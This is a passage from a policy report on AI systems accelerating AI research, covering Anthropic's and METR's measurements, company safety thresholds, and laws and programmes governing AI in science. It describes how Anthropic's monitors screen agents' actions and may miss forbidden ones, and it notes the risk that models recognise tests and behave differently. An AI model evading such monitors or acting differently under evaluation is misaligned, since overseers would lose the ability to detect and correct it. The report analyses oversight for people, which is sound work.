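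Success rates are more informative about research than usage is. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the true rates are lower if most of those tasks failed. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, which is consistent with the trouble the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had with open-ended questions.

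Anthropic tries to measure automation more directly. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

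Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The share of work led by AI can also rise without agents taking over anything that people used to do. If staff kept doing the same 100 tasks and agents led another 35 that nobody would have done before, AI would lead 26% of the total. The index would be more informative if Anthropic also tracked a fixed set of tasks over time.

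The company also published figures on how it supervises its agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action in advance and blocked about 21,000 of the month's roughly one billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of those to people.

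A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely attempt forbidden actions or that the monitors miss many of them. Anthropic could help outsiders tell the difference by planting forbidden actions and publishing the share that its monitors catch.

Anthropic says that safety work used 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one July week, and 12% of the computing power for the research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, which makes the figures conservative.

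### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 the company said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

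The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to its own threshold. METR (2026) had also judged in May that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

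The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmarks also test well-specified tasks, so the estimate is weaker evidence of whether models are getting better at judging which research is worth doing.

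METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace, and AI made it a further 60% faster. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of twofold acceleration could therefore depend on whether the threshold includes all of the acceleration or only AI's contribution.

Employees gave a much larger figure in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, where staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. People tend to make such estimates badly, but even if this one is accurate, the work as a whole could be going only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its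 own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that soon after METR published, on 10 November, it amended its prospectus to say that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

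METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. If they had crossed it, Anthropic took almost four months to report it.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

Anthropic's threshold works as an early warning, and crossing it does not oblige the company to stop. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, has promised a report on the company's pace and new safety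 and security measures.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has stricter written rules. The April 2025 version sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then strengthen its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months running, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its September report on research acceleration doesn't relate any of its measurements to these levels.

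Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, also has levels for accelerating and fully automating AI research. At the most advanced levels, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model or uses it internally on a large scale. The rule for internal use is useful because an agent can affect a company's research months before the public sees it.

In each case, the company defines the threshold, measures its own progress and decides what to do. It can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among its changes. A company may have good reasons to fix a poor definition, but outsiders need it to keep reporting against the old one for a while so they can see whether the change made a difference.

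A threshold based on measured progress also gives a late warning. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the acceleration, and even then its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. By the time a doubling is certain, a company will have been working at that speed for months. Anthropic was therefore right to base its November decision partly on forecasts. Its future decisions would be easier to trust if it said beforehand what forecast would be enough.

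### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals most directly with internal deployment. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 also sets requirements for internal deployment.

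Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life. But they have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model only when they are about to put it on the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may never be put on the market, and the EU's AI Act also has an exemption for research.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

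| Arrangement | Who sees what | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company safety framework** | Staff and directors see the evidence, and the public sees what the company publishes | On the company's own schedule | The company can stop its own work, but nobody can make it |
| **California's SB 53** | The public sees the framework, and the emergency-services office gets confidential summaries of internal risks | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets; serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
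| **New York's RAISE Act** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services gets reports of safety incidents | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| **EU code of practice** | The AI Office gets the company's framework and a report on each model | Before the model goes on the market | Under the AI Act, the office can demand information, restrict a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover |
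| **White House accord** | An outside auditor and a board committee review the company's controls | No binding deadline | None in law |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. It indicates how little these rules require for the internal use of models. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model might circumvent oversight.

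Faster research also falls largely outside SB 53, which covers catastrophes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A company whose research has doubled in speed has to tell the state only if it thinks the change creates such a risk, and the state may not publish what it learns. Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had crossed its threshold, and American securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors about anything important in a prospectus. Investors may therefore have better legal protection than anyone else against a false statement about Anthropic's pace of research. This protection would not help with a company that isn't selling shares to the public.

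### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access to systems and data comparable to what employees get. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

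METR's assessment began earlier as a separate project, but it is the best available test of the idea. It gave the public an independent estimate of Anthropic's pace and revealed that the private report was less certain than the public one. It also included unreleased models, which proved essential. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic had finished training three more models internally between July and October.

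But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions and identify where they relied on redacted evidence. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded but often can't judge whether it is right. This matters because METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

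McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that METR worries about. He also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive.

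The risk of helping competitors is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding the size of a bottleneck or the time a method saved, since a competitor learns little from a number without the technique behind it. thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part readers most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. A second evaluator, or a government body with security clearance, could read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing the redacted details to competitors.

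Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Relying on donations protects its judgement better than charging fees would. But a company that invited an evaluator can withdraw access after a harsh report, and the evaluator can't order the company to do anything. A law could fix both problems by guaranteeing access for a minimum period and letting the evaluator report serious concerns to a regulator without the company's permission.

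The number of evaluators will also need to grow, because the two and a half people who estimated a rate of progress from existing data could not have monitored 30,000 agents.

### Safety cases before large training runs

Evaluators who start work only after a model is trained can't prevent risks that arise during training. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before large training runs. It had already taken a similar step in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller ones, tested its safeguards and collected more evidence about the model's behaviour (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

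*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Those industries can usually describe a system in advance. The designer of an oil platform knows how strong its steel is, but an AI company doesn't know exactly what a model will be able to do until after training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless includes both training and release among the activities that developers should be able to justify.

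A safety case for training could deal with this uncertainty by covering the run in stages. The company would predict the model's abilities from smaller runs, set limits on how capable the model may become during training, and test it at fixed points. If the model did much better than predicted, for example on a test of hacking ability, the safety case would no longer apply, and the company would pause the run until it had written a new one.

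Anthropic's August risk report gives an example of such an argument for models already in internal use. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unknown faults affecting a model's behaviour everywhere are very unlikely. It expects little harm from the faults it knows about, and argues that its safeguards would probably limit any harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes and behaving differently in them. The main advantage of writing these claims down is that readers can challenge each one separately.

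The method works only if someone who wants to find faults reads the argument. A company that writes and approves its own safety case has a strong reason to find it convincing, particularly if billions of dollars of computers are idle. METR found that the February report didn't support its conclusion, which suggests that an outside reader makes a difference. In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil installation can't start work until the safety regulator has accepted its safety case. No regulator has that power over AI training, so for now the best a company could do is show its safety case to embedded evaluators before the training run and publish their verdict.

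### Common measures of automation

OpenAI believes the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Yeni Safak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measures like its own. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work per human day covers its research organisation and most types of agent. Anthropic's figure of six hours per human hour counts interactive agents and compares them with employees generally. The two figures can't currently be compared, so Anthropic's higher one doesn't show that it has automated more research.

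Both companies could start from the Epoch AI classifications they already use. OpenAI sorts agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each company could rate a random sample of tasks from every category on the AL0 to AL5 scale, and outside evaluators could re-rate some of them. Readers could then see where people were still making decisions. A shift from AL3 to AL4 in deciding what to work on would matter far more than the same shift in writing code.

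A standard report should also measure the pace of progress with a method chosen in advance, because METR's estimates for one company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The report should include internal models. It should also cover supervision by giving the share of planted violations that monitors caught, the number of cases people examined, and the computing power spent on safety.

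Anthropic and OpenAI have already published many of these figures voluntarily, which makes it hard to believe that the figures help competitors, as companies may claim. Companies may also object that the figures alarm investors. A better objection is that companies will try to improve whatever number they have to report. They could make automation look lower by having a person click "approve" on work that an agent led. Evaluators with access to the logs could catch this by checking how long each approval took, and an ethics committee could do the same in an automated laboratory.

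### Slowing the research down

Some people want AI companies to slow down as well as report. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are part of this campaign. Amodei calls for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

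The main objection is competition. Anthropic has argued that if one leading company paused alone, the pause would mostly change who was in front. So in June it called for a global mechanism, verifiable by each side, to slow or temporarily pause development. Meanwhile, the company has continued at about double its old speed. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, but Anthropic's argument also implies that companies will keep going when no such mechanism exists.

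Companies can't easily create the mechanism on their own. Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly may break antitrust law unless a government approves the agreement, and Trump has rejected new rules. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. The proposal's supporters can reply that a smaller agreement would still gain time if its members were far enough ahead, but that depends on how quickly others can catch up.

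Another difficulty is that a company can respond to a restriction on one model by moving processors to others. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. According to the company's figures, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. But the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction worked if the aim was to contain one dangerous model, but it did almost nothing to slow research in general.

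Governments could most easily verify a limit on the computing power used for large training runs, because data centres are hard to hide. Such a limit would slow progress, but it wouldn't directly remove the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks that most of it came from AI doing research. An agreement would therefore also have to limit the computing power that companies use to run research agents. An inspector outside a data centre can't tell whether an agent is working for a customer or designing the next model, so verifying this second limit would require access to the company's internal records.

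## Preparing regulators and national research systems

Most laws that affect research regulate a product or a hazard, such as a drug or a dangerous organism. Few apply to the work of choosing a question, analysing data and drawing a conclusion, so a project that runs entirely on computers may face no regulation until someone tries to use the result. The EU's AI Act is much broader but exempts a good deal of research.

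### The EU AI Act's research exemptions

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) describes two exemptions. One covers research, testing and development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The other covers systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as their output.

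The second exemption covers a system that a university builds to analyse cancer images and uses only for laboratory research. It doesn't cover a lung cancer diagnosis tool that a university buys from a company purely for research, because the company didn't develop the tool solely for research. Recital 25 of the AI Act confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them.

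By this reasoning, general-purpose models such as Claude fall outside the exemption, because their developers sell them for all kinds of work. An agent that a university builds around such a model is harder to classify, because it serves only research but relies on a model with broader uses.

Falling outside the exemption often makes little practical difference, because the Act's strictest duties apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and exam marking, and ordinary research isn't on the list. A chemistry agent, for example, may be subject to few requirements either way. The larger gap is that the Act, which mainly protects people from harmful AI systems, has no procedure for checking whether a finding produced by AI is true.

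The exemption matters more in medicine, where a research system can easily become a product. Meszaros and colleagues describe developers who start building a melanoma detector for hospitals, then decide to finish it only for research. It is unclear whether "sole purpose" applies to the whole project or only its final stage. They also imagine a device that sends conversations from a hospital room to a laboratory, where a model makes predictions that no doctor sees. If the model's purpose is diagnosis, this may count as real-world testing, which requires patients' consent and official approval. They think such attempts to avoid the rules would probably break the law, but a regulator would have to detect them before it could act.

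Researchers can also come under the Act by sharing the AI systems they build. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act doesn't properly account for the common practice of publishing these systems on sites such as GitHub alongside papers. A separate exemption for free and open-source systems should protect many of these researchers, but not those whose systems have high-risk uses.

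The European Commission planned to issue guidance on high-risk systems during 2026, and Interoperable Europe reports that stakeholders also asked for clarification of the research exemptions. The guidance would be most useful if it explained what happens when a system's purpose changes. Developers could record and date the purpose at the start, and the exemption could end on the day they decide to use the system for something else.

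### How medicines regulators assess evidence from AI

A drug that an AI agent designed has to pass the same tests as any other. Regulators do, however, need a way to judge AI models that produce or analyse the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed one in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance document with seven steps. One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose:

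1. **Define the question.** Which participants have such a low risk of the reaction that they don't need to stay in hospital?
2. **Define the context of use.** The company states what the model will do, what data it will use and whether any other evidence will inform the decision.
3. **Assess the risk.** This depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a mistake would be. Here both are high, because the model decides alone and a participant could die at home.
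4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model and its training data, and chooses tests that use data the model hasn't seen.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, collect more data, introduce safeguards, change the model or abandon it.

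The framework covers only models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*. It leaves out drug discovery. An agent that suggests a compound for liver disease would not have to go through the framework's seven steps, but an agent that analyses the compound's trial would. This is sensible because later tests can expose a bad compound unless a flawed analysis hides the problem.

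The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set out a similar approach in a 2024 reflection paper. A company assesses whether its AI system could endanger patients or heavily influence the agency's decision, and if so consults the agency early. Before a late-stage trial produces results, the company freezes the model so that it can't keep learning from the trial's data. When the stakes are high, the company should let the EMA examine the model's design, training data and development logs.

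In March 2025, the EMA approved an AI tool for use in drug trials for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists judge liver biopsies. The agency found that one pathologist using it gave more consistent results than the usual panel of three. The approval covers a locked version, and a major change could require a new assessment. The FDA accepted the same tool in December 2025.

Research agents fit this procedure less well than AIM-NASH does. An agent that chooses its own analyses has no fixed context of use, and its developer may withdraw the underlying model before a four-year trial ends. A company could keep a frozen copy of an openly released model. Alternatively, it could use the agent only to write the analysis code, which people would check and lock before anyone sees the results. The second option seems better because regulators already know how to inspect code.

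In early 2026 the two agencies published ten common principles for AI in drug development. RAPS's *DIA* reports that the agencies' officials told an industry meeting that international collaboration was influencing their policies. Common rules also save companies from preparing two sets of evidence about the same model.

The FDA has already shown that a company can't blame its AI for regulatory violations. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When investigators found that the company hadn't properly validated its processes, its representatives allegedly said the AI had never told them about the requirement.

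Computer-generated evidence may also become more common before trials begin. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies with references to "nonclinical" studies, which include computer modelling. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* explains that the rule adds no new testing requirements and should take effect in February 2027, unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. Companies must still show that a model suits the decision it is meant to support, and the FDA says animal studies may remain important where a drug's toxicity involves several organs.

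In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that leadership turnover had made the pace of the FDA's AI strategy hard to predict. In November, the agency still described a regulatory framework as a key priority (FDA, 2026). It now calls AI "Super Intelligence" under a presidential order.

### What more drug candidates would mean for trials

Good rules for judging evidence won't help if agencies and hospitals can't handle the number of drugs. Suppose 100 candidates a year enter phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. Half go on to phase 2, 30% of those reach phase 3, and companies seek approval for 60% of the drugs that complete phase 3. These percentages are fairly close to the industry's past rates. Suppose also that each drug needs 50 participants in phase 1, 200 in phase 2 and 2,000 in phase 3.

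| | Today | Twice as many candidates | Twice as many, and 80% pass phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter phase 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Enter phase 2 | 50 | 100 | 160 |
| Enter phase 3 | 15 | 30 | 48 |
| Applications for approval | 9 | 18 | 29 |
| Participants needed | 45,000 | 90,000 | 138,000 |

If AI doubles the number of drug candidates and also makes them safer, trials need three times as many participants. Safer compounds aren't necessarily more effective, so many would still fail in the large, expensive final trials. Companies might respond by testing only their best candidates, since they pay for most trials. But public hospitals and universities run trials too, and competing companies may all choose the same fashionable targets.

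A shortage of reviewers has different effects at different stages of drug regulation. In the United States, a company can generally start testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects. If applications double and the number of reviewers doesn't, each application gets less attention, but trials can still start on schedule. A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so a shortage at that stage causes delays.

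Fees partly solve this problem, because companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for each approval application that includes clinical data. But new reviewers need years of experience before they can judge a difficult application. In 2025, the US government announced that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers.

The FDA is testing a faster way to follow trials. Companies normally collect and analyse their data, then send them to the agency in batches. According to Mondaq, AstraZeneca and Amgen are running two early cancer trials in which FDA scientists see the important results as they emerge. This could shorten the wait between trial phases, but it won't make patients easier to recruit, and it gives reviewers more to monitor.

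### National programmes for AI in science

Governments are funding programmes to increase AI-assisted research. The American, British and European programmes date from autumn 2025, and China published its plan slightly earlier.

| Programme | What it funds | Money and dates | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Genesis Mission** | A Department of Energy platform that connects federal data, supercomputers, AI agents and automated laboratories | Presidential order in November 2025; $320 million announced that December; first demonstration due by August 2026 | Security checks on users, rules on who owns results, annual reports to the president |
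| **UK AI for Science Strategy** | Data, computing, training and automated laboratories, with an early focus on drug discovery | Published in November 2025; up to £137 million | Funders' existing conditions, and studies of AI's effects by the Metascience Unit |
| **EU strategy and RAISE pilot** | A virtual institute that pools computing, data and researchers | Strategy in October 2025; €107 million pilot from November 2025; €600 million for access to computing | The AI Act, and voluntary guidelines on generative AI in research |
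| **China's "AI Plus" plan** | Scientific models, datasets and upgrades to research facilities | Published in August 2025; no single budget | Ethics review, with a second expert review for developing some highly autonomous systems |

The budgets aren't directly comparable. For example, the American figure comes on top of existing national laboratories and supercomputers, while much of the European money is for computing.

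By February 2026 the Genesis Mission had agreements with 24 organisations, including several leading AI companies, and had published 26 scientific challenges. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. If the government measured productivity by counting papers, AI agents could reach that target quickly without discovering much. The mission's formal oversight mainly covers security and ownership, so the mission needs a separate way to check which results are true.

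Britain has gone further in studying the effects of its own policies. The Metascience Unit, which the government and UKRI set up in 2024 with an initial £10 million, runs experiments on how to fund and organise research and supports fellowships on how AI is changing science. Its initial budget is small, but a study costs much less than a national programme that rewards the wrong thing.

China's second review applies to the development of autonomous decision systems that could threaten safety or health. It might well cover software that controls hazardous experiments, but probably not agents that work only on computers.

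### The Research 7+ commitments

Some of the organisations that run these programmes also cooperate through Research 7+, a group of public funders and research bodies from the G7 countries and their partners. It met in Ottawa in November 2025 and agreed on three projects, which NSERC's *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* describes:

- **A shared talent hub**, led by seven countries including Canada, France and Japan, would offer fellowships that researchers can take from one country to another. Members would also exchange time on their supercomputers.
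- **Common data standards**, led by Canada, Italy, the United States and Germany, would let researchers send an analysis to another country's data, so that sensitive records never have to leave.
- **Principles for responsible use**, led by Germany and Britain, would cover disclosure and say when AI use is inappropriate. They would also explain what safety case researchers need when AI plays a material part in generating or validating a scientific claim.

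Each project had objectives for the following twelve months, but the commitments were "aspirational and not binding", and countries offered only "possible" resources. The group's members also disagreed on some points. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, didn't want to treat AI's energy use as an ethical issue.

The principles could still have an effect, because the leaders discussed making them enforceable through public funding. Without needing a treaty, each funder could add them to the grant conditions in its next call for proposals, and researchers who ignored them could lose funding.

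Rapid progress in AI is a problem even for a one-year plan. As a thought experiment rather than a forecast, Mark Daley, NSERC's scholar in residence for AI, suggests imagining that AI's research ability doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would more than triple during the plan's twelve months and increase more than a hundredfold during a four-year doctorate. This shows why principles that name particular tools will date quickly, while a rule that someone must be able to reproduce a result will last longer.

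### Australia's review of its own readiness

A government that wants to know how prepared it is could start with the questions in Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025). The eight discussion papers examine research methods, funding, computing, science advice, publishing, skills and law. They found weaknesses in most of these areas:

- **Funding.** The Australian Research Council spent A$240 million on AI research from 2010 to 2023, slightly more than on quantum physics. But the AI money went mostly to separate projects, while quantum physics had a series of long-term centres.
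- **Computing.** Australia has limited high-performance computing and depends on foreign suppliers for chips, so it could decide to build a supercomputer and be unable to get the parts.
- **Data.** The country has no coherent national policy on research data and no open-science strategy.
- **Advice to government.** Nobody had written guidelines on using AI in science advice, although general rules cover government advisers.
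- **Law.** The government had consulted on rules for high-risk AI but still had work to do on anticipating later harms. The Academy wants a single AI Act and an independent regulator.

The most useful finding is that part of the money universities receive automatically depends on publication measures, which AI could make unreliable. A university that used AI agents to publish more might gain funding at the expense of one that didn't, and the government has no obvious replacement for the funding formula.

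The review is weaker on agents. It describes AI "scientists" as "on the horizon", although earlier that year a workshop's reviewers had scored an AI-written paper above the acceptance threshold. Its paper on regulation also doesn't examine whether medicines regulators or biosafety committees could cope with more work. In Australia, ethics committees approve most drug trials and the medicines regulator is only notified, so a surge in drug candidates would reach those committees first.

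The Australian Academy of Science says it wanted to start a discussion, and the papers do that well. For each gap, a government would still need to name a responsible body, set a deadline and choose a measure of progress, or the next review could easily find the same gaps.

### Whether to adopt AI quickly or deliberate first

The Academy wants Australia to move fast but also think carefully, and governments often disagree about which should come first. The strongest case for speed is in *A New National Purpose*, a report from the British think tank the Tony Blair Institute. Boakye, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could help solve urgent problems in health and climate, and that Britain will fall behind if its researchers are slow to use it. They want the government to create high-quality scientific datasets, require all new publicly funded research data to be digital from 2030, make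 visas cheaper for AI researchers, and set up independent laboratories for risky long-term work.

AI already benefits some fields. With AlphaFold, biologists can predict in minutes protein structures that used to take years of experiments to determine. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have received a drug sooner. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so its success is weak evidence that general research agents will be equally valuable. The institute's donors include the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing for AI, so the institute's larger economic claims need independent support.

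Catherine Aiken, Steph Batalis and Greg Tananbaum argue for adopting AI more carefully in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They say AI has cut some of their own data work from months to weeks or days, but they worry that researchers feel pushed into using tools they don't understand. In a 2025 survey they cite, 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

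Aiken and colleagues propose "speed bumps", meaning time for scientists to discuss what AI should do as well as what it can do. They want permanent forums for researchers, funders, companies and governments, and more research on how well AI performs scientific tasks. They don't call for binding rules before anyone may use AI, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Boakye and colleagues also want more training and a forum of funders to discuss research integrity and AI safety.

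The main disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Supporters of speed can argue that a forum may take years to agree, by which time the tools will have changed. Their own report illustrates how quickly this happens, since in February 2025 it placed fully autonomous AI scientists "well beyond current frontiers". People who prefer to deliberate can reply that habits are hard to reverse, because even if a university cancelled a software licence in a day, it would still have a generation of students who never learned to analyse data.

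Aiken and colleagues point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Leading biologists had already called for a pause on the riskiest experiments in 1974, and official American guidelines followed in 1976. The discussion worked partly because the dangerous work had stopped in the meantime, so the example supports pausing risky work as well as holding forums.

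Governments can adopt AI now where people can easily check the output and undo mistakes, as with computer code or literature searches, and learn from the results. They should deliberate before adopting it for uses that are hard to reverse, such as letting agents run hazardous laboratories or automating the routine work that trains students. The forums for these deliberations should have a deadline and a default rule that applies if members can't agree.

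### A readiness test for a ministry

A ministry could check its preparations against five requirements. It should ask for evidence that each has been met, because almost any government can produce a strategy document without meeting them.

| Requirement | Evidence that it exists | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| **A named responsible body** | One office that must act when a project falls between regulators | A committee that only gives advice |
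| **Monitoring data** | Monthly figures on grant applications, trial requests, waiting times and accidents | A survey every few years |
| **Surge capacity** | Trained reviewers on standby, and money that becomes available when waiting times pass a set limit | A plan to hire people once there is a backlog |
| **Authority to run trials** | Legal permission to test a new procedure on a random share of cases, with an end date | A pilot with nothing to compare it with |
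| **Power to stop** | An official who can halt dangerous work within hours, including in private laboratories | The power to withdraw a public grant |

Surge capacity takes the longest to build. If an agency can assess 60 drug applications a year and starts receiving 90, after two years it will have a backlog of a full year's work. If reviewers take two years to train, the agency has to start hiring before the extra applications arrive, so it needs to track earlier stages, such as the number of drugs entering phase 1.

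The ministry can run a drill to test whether an automated experiment can be stopped. On a Friday evening, it could tell its staff that an AI agent in a privately funded laboratory has begun making a hazardous material, then time how long it takes them to reach someone with both the legal authority and the practical means to shut down the equipment.
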